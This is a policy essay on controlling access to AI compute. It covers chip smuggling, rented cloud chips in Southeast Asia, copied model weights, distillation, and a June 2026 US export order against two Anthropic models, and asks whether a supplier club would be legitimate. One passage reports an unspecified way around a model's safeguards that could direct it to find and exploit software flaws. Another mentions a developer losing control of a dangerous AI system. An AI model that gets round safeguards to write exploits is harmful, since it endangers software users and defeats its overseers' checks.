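On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Senator Elizabeth Warren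 also blamed the government for letting Nvidia put profits before security, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

The hearing did not establish how many chips Megaspeed received. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) considers this the most important question and describes Huang's answers as evasive.

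Megaspeed's history suggests that checking a buyer's address can reveal little. In October 2023, the US government blocked AI chip sales to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. About three weeks later, according to McGuire, a newly registered Singapore company took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. Megaspeed ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips with outside financing and a large commitment from Alibaba. Exporters needed no licence because the buyer was, on paper, Singaporean.

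In June 2025, Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal list of companies it would not sell to, but other companies kept supplying it with Nvidia chips. Denial notifications are meant to solve this problem, but Nvidia's refusal was private, and since the sales needed no licence, no government had a refusal to report. The November 2026 rule requires licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, so officials will now be able to refuse applications and share those refusals.

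A club would have to stop smugglers before the chips reach China, where selling them isn't illegal, so it would need help from countries on the route. The Nuclear Suppliers Group already treats a state's position on a transit route as a reason to admit it, and a chip club could admit Singapore and Malaysia on the same grounds. Washington has so far relied more on threats. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, warns that countries tolerating evasion may face import restrictions or stricter licensing. Location checks on the chips would also help, whoever runs them.

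### Rented chips

A company that rents computing power receives neither the chip nor the know-how to make one. The cloud industry has long relied on three BIS advisory opinions that such remote access is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). As a result, a Chinese company needed a licence to put AI chips in its own data centre in Malaysia, but not to rent the same chips from a Malaysian company.

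Chinese companies have used this freedom extensively. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 in Japan. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was deploying 36,000 Blackwell chips there in a $2.5 billion project. Each chip has about the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so together they equal about 90,000 H100s, slightly more than Huawei's campus at Horinger.

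ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts rented compute beside the other sources, in H100-equivalents:

| Source of compute | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented chips | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
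| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, also came to about 2.8 million. This supports the total but is little evidence of how much of it is rented. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range, 670,000 to 9 million. The upper figure is roughly everything available for commercial rent minus what American AI labs use, and King thinks the true number is probably near the lower figure. Cloud providers could settle the matter, but the four largest American ones would not tell ChinaTalk how much they rent to Chinese companies.

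Chinese companies seem able to use this compute for large-scale training. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can train at this scale remotely, because of the delay in sending data so far. That delay seems to matter little, because during training the chips exchange data mostly with one another inside the data centre, and only the instructions and results have to travel to China.

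The November 2026 rule makes this harder by requiring licences above a threshold of about 760 H200s. The ByteDance project is more than a hundred times that size, and INF Tech's chips would exceed the threshold about sevenfold. According to Morrison Foerster, linked data centres are counted together, and the rule also covers operators that take on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency says it wants to treat remote access more like physical shipments.

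The rule restricts China's ability to rent large quantities of chips it can't buy. McGuire calls this a prohibition, but BIS will review applications case by case, so the effect depends on how many it approves. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a website shows its users. Companies can use the same chips for recommendations and for training, so how well the exemption works depends on how much operators know about what their customers are doing.

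It also leaves out data centres in the United States, where BIS has few means of controlling who rents the chips. The Remote Access Security Act would change this by letting BIS regulate remote access itself. The House passed a first version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House has since passed a revised version, but this is not among the three chip bills now due to join the defence package. A weaker bill of June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

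Tan gives several reasons not to restrict rentals. The United States might learn about Chinese AI by watching what the renters do, and it could save a cutoff for a crisis, since it can use that threat only once. Stricter rules could also push data centres in Southeast Asia towards Chinese chips. The intelligence argument is weaker than it looks, because Tan also thinks Chinese companies choose data centres outside the United States partly to avoid American surveillance. The argument for saving a cutoff is better, because a provider can end a rental, which gives a club leverage for as long as the renter depends on the rented computing.

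For now, rental mostly weakens the club. Tan suggests that access to the best chips abroad is one reason Beijing feels less need to import them. Renting improves China's best alternative to the club's offer, and companies in likely member states rent out the chips. Japan restricted its equipment makers at Washington's request, while a Japanese cloud company supplied Tencent with access to the kind of chips that such equipment is used to make.

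### Copied weights

A club could put model weights on its control list, as the United States did in a January 2025 rule that it never enforced and later withdrew. The rule covered only models with unpublished weights that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it exempted any less capable than the best open model. Each powerful open release would therefore have left fewer models under control.

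The exemption for open models follows an old principle. Wassenaar's lists don't cover technology or software "in the public domain", meaning that its owner has made it available without restrictions on sharing it further. The principle was meant to protect ordinary science and publishing, and it rests on the assumption that anything truly sensitive will stay secret. But an AI company can spend heavily on a model and then publish the weights to attract users. A release by a developer in a member state makes the model available at once to every buyer who was refused it, without anyone breaking a no-undercut rule, and the club can't control releases by developers in China.

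A club could drop the exemption and require its members' developers to get permission before releasing powerful models. The developers would object, and so would some chipmakers. In his statement to the Senate, Huang called open models important to American innovation and useful for safety research. The restriction would also achieve little if Chinese developers released similar models some months later, though the delay might be long enough to repair software that the models could attack.

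Chips still limit what someone can do with a copied model. Suppose a model's weights consist of a trillion numbers, each stored in one byte. The model fits on a portable drive, and eight H200 chips have just enough memory to run it. A company with 100,000 of these chips could run 12,500 copies at once. By limiting chips, a club can therefore keep a country from using a model across its economy or armed forces. It can't realistically keep a small group from obtaining eight chips, and for some dangers, such as help with designing a biological weapon, one copy may be enough.

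### Learning from another model's answers

A developer that can't get a model's weights can still learn from its answers. In distillation, the developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. At $10 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), a billion tokens of answers would cost $10,000. The developer still needs chips to train its own model, but far fewer than it would need to discover everything in those answers by trial and error.

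On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

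Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, a club that controls chips would be controlling the wrong thing. But Chinese developers have also gained from rented and smuggled chips, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much each has contributed.

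Export officers can do little about distillation, because the answers look like any other text and customers have paid for them. But the model's developer can verify who its customers are, limit how much each may ask, and look for accounts whose questions resemble a training set. Developers could also warn one another about customers they have turned away, as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group do. Otherwise, a company that loses its account with one developer can open an account with another.

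### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government went further and restricted access to two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public with safeguards that limited some cybersecurity work, while Mythos 5 was available to fewer users, with some of those safeguards removed.

Mayer Brown recounts that an American company warned senior officials about a way around the model's safeguards, which could have let a user direct the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. This was the first known use of American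 export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic could not tell them from American users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone the same day. Many customers used the models through other companies' software, which made it even harder to know who the users were. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

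The order's legal basis was uncertain. The department cited its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. But BIS had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and it had said in the three advisory opinions that remote access was not an export. The Remote Access Security Act also suggests that many in Congress thought BIS lacked this power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

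On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approved users were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained under the order. The same day, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its new models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 30 June, after 18 days, the department ended the order for both of Anthropic's models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

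### A club of model suppliers

The order showed that a government can stop the supply of a hosted model within hours, much faster than a supplier can act on chips it has delivered. Access can return just as quickly once the problem is fixed. Hosted models would therefore suit conditional access well, if developers knew who their users were.

But a club needs several suppliers, and most of the states that would form a chip club don't have frontier models to withhold. The main suppliers of advanced models are the United States and China. When Washington cut off foreigners in June, including its allies, it had no need to consult those allies because none of them could have supplied an equivalent model.

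The allies could instead join as trusted partners, with guaranteed access to restricted models in return for following security rules and adopting the same chip controls. This would resemble the exchange in O'Keefe's Chips for Peace, and it could compensate a Dutch or Korean government for lost sales to China in a way that money might not. The first list of partners was a poor start, since the organisations Anthropic described were all American. An ally that depends on a model Washington can switch off overnight also has good reason to build its own, or to keep a copy of an open Chinese model, which could not be withdrawn.

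### Adding cloud services to the control list

If a chip club added large-scale cloud computing to its control list, its members would agree on a threshold, check who ultimately owns each large customer, and send one another denial notifications when they refused a customer. They would also need domestic laws on rentals from data centres in their own territory, because ordinary export controls don't cover those. If an American provider refused a Chinese company, a common rule would stop that company from renting from a Japanese provider instead.

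This would close most of the rental gap, at least for projects big enough to train frontier models. By ChinaTalk's central estimates, China would lose about a million H100-equivalents, or 36% of its compute. The loss could come quickly, since the chips are in other countries' data centres. Stopping smuggling would only slow the growth of China's compute, because nobody can retrieve the chips that have arrived.

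A ban on renting chips to Chinese developers would shift part of their demand elsewhere, and could increase smuggling. After Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers took more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China in about three months, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI cites. A ban would also give Chinese developers another reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips. The club would have to tighten its checks on smuggling at the same time. Customer records would help, because if a cloud company can't name the users of the 50,000 chips it claims to have, the chips may be somewhere else.

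Adding cloud services to the control list would do much less to control the copying of models. It would slow distillation somewhat, because a developer still needs computing power to train on the answers it has collected from another model, but the developer could keep collecting answers unless the companies selling them refused its business. It would not recover published or stolen copies of a model's weights. A supplier club that controls chips can limit only how many of those copies run at once, and that limit will rise as chips improve and developers fit the same abilities into smaller models.

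## Is it legitimate to deny computing power to states outside the club?

Nuclear suppliers and their customers have argued for decades about who may refuse a sale. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises that the treaty's members have an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". It also commits them to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. States without nuclear weapons regard these terms as part of what they received in return for agreeing not to acquire the bomb. The Nuclear Suppliers Group later added conditions that aren't in the treaty, and more than 140 of the treaty's members have no vote in the group.

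The Non-Aligned Movement, which consists mostly of developing countries, has long complained that trade restrictions hamper this right, according to SIPRI (2024). The exemption for India in 2008 strengthened the complaint. India can import reactors although it never signed the treaty, while suppliers may refuse enrichment technology to a country that signed it and opened its whole nuclear programme to inspectors.

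The legal case against the suppliers is weaker than the political one. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects only uses that respect the treaty's ban on spreading weapons, and SIPRI notes that the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties don't oblige anyone to transfer technology. A supplier can therefore refuse a particular sale without breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the promise to facilitate exchange must rule out some refusals, and the treaty gives no one the authority to decide which, so each supplier in effect judges its own conduct.

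### The votes at the United Nations

China took this quarrel to the UN General Assembly, which adopted *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. Later versions received 94 votes in 2022 and 105 in 2024, and the Assembly adopted a fourth version on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. According to 万 and 曹's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (2026), China's foreign ministry said that the resolution had again passed with many votes in favour, but gave no figures.

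These resolutions aren't binding. The UN General Assembly's 2024 version urges states not to keep restrictions that conflict with their obligations, and objects to "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports for peaceful purposes, especially to developing countries. It also broadens the treaty's language by recognising a right of "all States" to exchange technology for peaceful purposes in general, since Article IV gives a right only to the treaty's members and only in nuclear energy.

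The 2024 text mentions neither chips nor AI, but in 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman linked the new resolution to AI and to the widening technological gap between rich and poor countries, and condemned the building of a technological "iron curtain". According to SIPRI, many governments and commentators see the campaign as an attempt to discredit American chip controls. In its *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"* (2024), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China wants a stronger role for the UN and protection of every state's right to peaceful technology. China could want both, and its motives don't show that the other supporters' grievances are unfounded.

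Those supporters don't all oppose supplier clubs. In *Singapore's Explanation of Vote After the Vote on L.55* (2021), Singapore's foreign ministry called the first resolution compatible with existing non-proliferation arrangements. Brazil voted for the 2024 text while finishing its terms as chair of two of the clubs. The sentence about undue restrictions was more divisive than the rest. A committee of the UN General Assembly (2024) kept it by 87 votes to 53, with 22 abstentions, a month before 105 states supported the whole text. China had softened one demand since the 2022 version, which called for the clubs to be "open to participation by all states". The 2024 version called only for them to be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates".

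Australia, which permanently chairs the Australia Group, gave the fullest reply for the suppliers in the UN Secretary-General's report of the same name (2022). It said there was no evidence that any country had lost a peaceful import because of a club. It said members refuse a sale only when their own officials see an unacceptable risk of diversion, and that sharing information makes them confident enough to approve others. It argued that if the clubs had to open their discussions to everyone, members would share less and cautious officials would refuse more sales. It also argued that every state has a sovereign right to control its exports. New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, in *United Nations General Assembly*, added that it had seen no evidence that removing the clubs would help sustainable development.

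The point about caution is sound, since a licensing officer who knows less about a buyer has more reason to refuse a sale. The claim about evidence is harder to assess because refusals are confidential and the government that refuses a sale also decides whether the buyer's purpose was peaceful. A wrongly refused buyer would therefore struggle to prove the mistake. Some suppliers also cite studies in which countries with export controls trade more high-technology goods, but this is weak evidence that the controls increase trade, because countries with advanced industries are more likely to have both.

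Australia's defence would also fit a compute club badly. The older clubs can say they refuse only suspected weapons programmes, but American chip controls cover nearly every large buyer in China, including companies that nobody suspects of working for the army.

### A standard for judging a club

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane propose a standard for judging international institutions. They define a legitimate institution as one with the right to rule, meaning that it is justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and that those it addresses have a reason to comply besides fear or self-interest. They deliberately set the standard lower than justice, because states need to cooperate before they agree on what would be fully just.

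A club's members can fairly answer that they don't rule anyone when they refuse a single sale, since a seller may choose its customers. But if the club makes supply depend on the buyer passing a law, its members are deciding part of another country's legislation.

Buchanan and Keohane's first requirement for legitimacy is the continuing consent of democratic states. They give less weight to the consent of autocracies, whose governments may not speak for their people. A club of the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, all democracies, would have its members' consent, so it passes this test as an agreement among sellers. But it would also regulate buyers, and in that role it fails, because Brazil, India and South Africa are democracies too and would be living under conditions they had not accepted.

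Minimal moral acceptability means that an institution must not persist in serious injustice, especially violations of basic human rights. Refusing to sell 100,000 chips for a new data centre doesn't come close to that. A total embargo might, if hospitals depended on AI for diagnosis and the club also cut off rented computing. The club would have to review its conditions as countries came to rely more on AI.

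An institution passes the test of comparative benefit if it does something useful that no feasible alternative would do better. A universal agreement on AI would have a stronger claim to consent, but states aren't close to reaching one. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions and over American and European objections. A club that made developers test dangerous models could therefore offer outsiders something they couldn't soon get elsewhere. The present allied controls contain no such requirement, so they offer outsiders much less. If they slow Chinese AI development, that may benefit the United States, but it doesn't obviously benefit a country such as Kenya.

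Buchanan and Keohane add that an institution loses legitimacy if its conduct departs too far from its stated aims. The 25% charge on H200 sales to China is a problem by this standard because it raises the suspicion that Washington is selling exemptions from a security rule.

A supplier club has to be accountable to outsiders as well as to its members. When the Netherlands refuses an export licence, the Dutch parliament can question the trade minister about it, but the parliament of the buyer's country can't. Buchanan and Keohane want outsiders to be able to challenge both what an institution does and the terms on which it judges itself. None of the four existing clubs gives outsiders a formal way to do this, and a compute club modelled on them would have the same fault.

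The older clubs publish their lists and guidelines, so they are more transparent than their critics sometimes suggest, but they don't publish their refusals. A compute club could release the number of applications and refusals for each destination, the general grounds for refusal, and the average wait, while keeping buyers' names and intelligence secret. That would let outsiders check for bias without the loss of information that Australia fears.

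### What is different about compute

A country that can't buy an enrichment plant can still buy fuel and run nuclear power stations. Few countries would want their own plant even if suppliers offered one. Broadly refusing to sell a country AI chips does far more damage to ordinary life, because it also keeps the country from using them to read medical scans, run a tutoring program in a local language or design a factory's products.

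Most countries have almost no AI computing power. Researchers at the University of Oxford found AI data centres in only 32 countries, about one in six, in a count that The New York Times published in June 2025. The count covered nine large cloud companies, so it would have missed some private and state-owned sites, and others have opened since. Total computing power is even more concentrated, mostly in the United States and China.

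Export controls explain little of this gap. Most countries without AI data centres lack the money, electricity or customers for them, and unrestricted chip sales would not change that. But a club could make the gap harder to close. A country that became rich enough to build data centres in 2030 would have to buy chips on conditions set by the countries that had built earlier.

A state excluded from a compute club would receive nothing for accepting the club's controls. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states gave up nuclear weapons in return for peaceful technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament, so excluded states can accuse the nuclear suppliers of breaking a bargain. A compute club would have made no such bargain, which makes its legal position easier but its moral position worse. A state that has been promised nothing also has little reason to help the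 club, for example by stopping smuggled chips in its ports.

Defenders of a club can reply that it would also serve the interests of the states it excludes if it prevented a disaster. If a developer lost control of a dangerous AI system, or a terrorist used one to design a pathogen, people in countries with no data centres would suffer too, and perhaps suffer more where hospitals are poor. Those countries can't protect themselves by staying out of AI.

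This is a strong argument for safety rules, but it supports a club only if the members also apply the rules at home, where most of the computing power is. It does not support refusals meant to preserve a commercial or military lead.

A second reply is that the club can keep its controls narrow. Belfield would set the threshold for regulating training runs so high that only a few companies reach it, and would raise it over time. A quantity limit on chips could work in a similar way. If the club let any buyer have 1,000 H200s without conditions, those chips would need about eight years at 40% of their peak speed to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. But they could run 125 copies of a model with a trillion one-byte weights, enough for a national health service to do a great deal.

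Such a limit would leave most ordinary computing alone, as defenders claim, but not for long if it stayed fixed, because a large economy may soon need far more than 1,000 chips just to run trained models. A fixed limit would also provide less security over time, because better methods will let developers train more capable models on the same number of chips. The club would therefore have to revise the limit often, each time weighing buyers' needs against members' fears.

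### What trade law allows

Under Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may not restrict exports by quotas, licences or other measures, apart from duties and similar charges. The United States, the European Union and Japan relied on this rule when they challenged China's export quotas on rare earths, and won in 2014. Refusing export licences for chips is the same kind of restriction, so the members of a chip club would need an exception.

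Article XXI allows a government to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in any of three situations. The first concerns nuclear materials, so the treaty expressly covers uranium. The second concerns arms and other goods that supply a military establishment, which would include chips for an army but is unlikely to extend to those for a bank. Most refusals to supply chips would have to rely on the third, "war or other emergency in international relations".

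The United States maintains that each government decides for itself whether the security exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. It held that a panel can check whether an emergency exists, and that the measure must have at least a plausible link to the security interest the government names. In December 2022 another panel rejected the American claim that the exception covered tariffs on steel and aluminium, finding that the international tensions behind them were not grave enough to count as an emergency.

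China filed its complaint against the American chip controls that same month by requesting consultations, the first stage of a WTO dispute. The United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security, and two years later the case had gone no further. Even if China won, the ruling might have no effect, because the WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019. A losing government can keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing it, as Washington did over steel.

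Controls aimed at China's armed forces would have a reasonable chance of passing the 2019 test, though the 25% charge would make good faith harder to show. A safety club might have more trouble justifying a refusal to supply a friendly country. The United States has no emergency in its relations with Chile, for example, and Chile's lack of a law on AI testing would not create one.

The club could instead rely on Article XX, which permits measures necessary to protect human life as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily between countries or disguise protectionism. Nobody has tested this exception for AI. The members' case would be much stronger if their own developers had to meet the same standard.

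### Remedies

**Open membership on published criteria** answers the objections about consent and arbitrary treatment. Buyers fear arbitrary groupings like the country tiers that the United States abandoned. Publishing criteria isn't enough, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group does so and any member can still block a candidate for its own reasons. A compute club could instead admit every state that meets the criteria unless two-thirds of the members object and give their reasons. If the criteria included being a democracy, which O'Keefe leaves undecided, some states would always be refused, however well they regulated AI.

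Full members also get access to confidential information about refused exports, which the founders won't want to share with everyone. They could offer a separate status that guarantees supply without that access. This would satisfy a country that wants chips more than influence.

Benefit-sharing answers the objections about cost and the missing bargain. O'Keefe thinks a club must share benefits to be legitimate, and would require the countries that gain most from AI to pay. He concedes that some developing countries think the IAEA's benefit-sharing programmes have fallen short, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries at the UN, complains that bodies such as the IAEA divide their resources unevenly between security and peaceful uses. A club could meet this complaint by making contributions compulsory and fixing recipients'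 share in its founding text.

The amounts need not be large. One per cent of Nvidia's expected output for 2026 equals about 230,000 H100s, or about 1,400 for each of the roughly 160 countries outside the Oxford count. At $40,000 for a chip as fast as 2.5 H100s, the hardware would cost about $3.7 billion in total, before buildings and electricity. Many of the smallest countries would do better with computing time in a regional data centre. This would also reduce the risk that a state takes its share and leaves the club, but the state would depend on whoever ran the data centre.

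**Supply guarantees** address that worry about dependence. The closest nuclear precedent is the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which has held a reserve of low-enriched uranium since 2019. A country with a safeguards agreement can buy from the bank if its normal supply fails for reasons unrelated to its conduct or to commercial terms. Some developing countries feared that suppliers would use the bank to argue that nobody else needed to enrich uranium.

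A store of chips would work less well because chips, unlike uranium, go out of date within a few years. The club could instead reserve computing capacity in several member states, so that no single government could cut a recipient off. Rich countries also worry about being cut off. After Washington barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that the technology's potential should be available to all countries, as The National reported.

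An appeal process answers the objection about accountability, and the UN Security Council offers a useful model. Its al-Qaeda sanctions committee once listed people without independent review. After legal defeats in Europe, the Council created an ombudsperson in 2009 to examine requests for removal. A consensus rule normally lets a single member keep a refusal in place, but since 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect unless the whole committee agrees to reject it or a member refers the case to the Council.

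A compute club could let a refused buyer appeal to reviewers with security clearance, none of them from the refusing state. They could see the intelligence, give the buyer a summary, and order a new decision within 90 days. Governments would resist letting them approve a sale, probably rightly, because the reviewers wouldn't bear the consequences. Even without that power, the reviewers would make it harder for a government to disguise a trade dispute as a security risk.

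**A voice for recipients** answers the objection about consent more directly than the others. O'Keefe wants recipients to take the lead in deciding what benefits they receive. It is harder to decide how much say they should have over the restrictions. If every state had an equal vote, more than a hundred importers could loosen the rules against the wishes of five suppliers, and the suppliers would go back to acting alone. The club could instead require a majority of suppliers and a majority of recipients to approve any new condition on buyers. It could leave technical changes to the control list to the suppliers, after a comment period, because chips change too quickly for both groups to negotiate every entry.

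None of these remedies would persuade a country that the club is legitimate if the club exists to exclude it. If the members had already decided to keep China a generation behind, it would gain nothing from an appeal or a vote on safety conditions. The members would have to defend that policy as a judgment about the danger China poses to them, and they couldn't expect China or countries that don't share the judgment to feel any duty to help enforce it.
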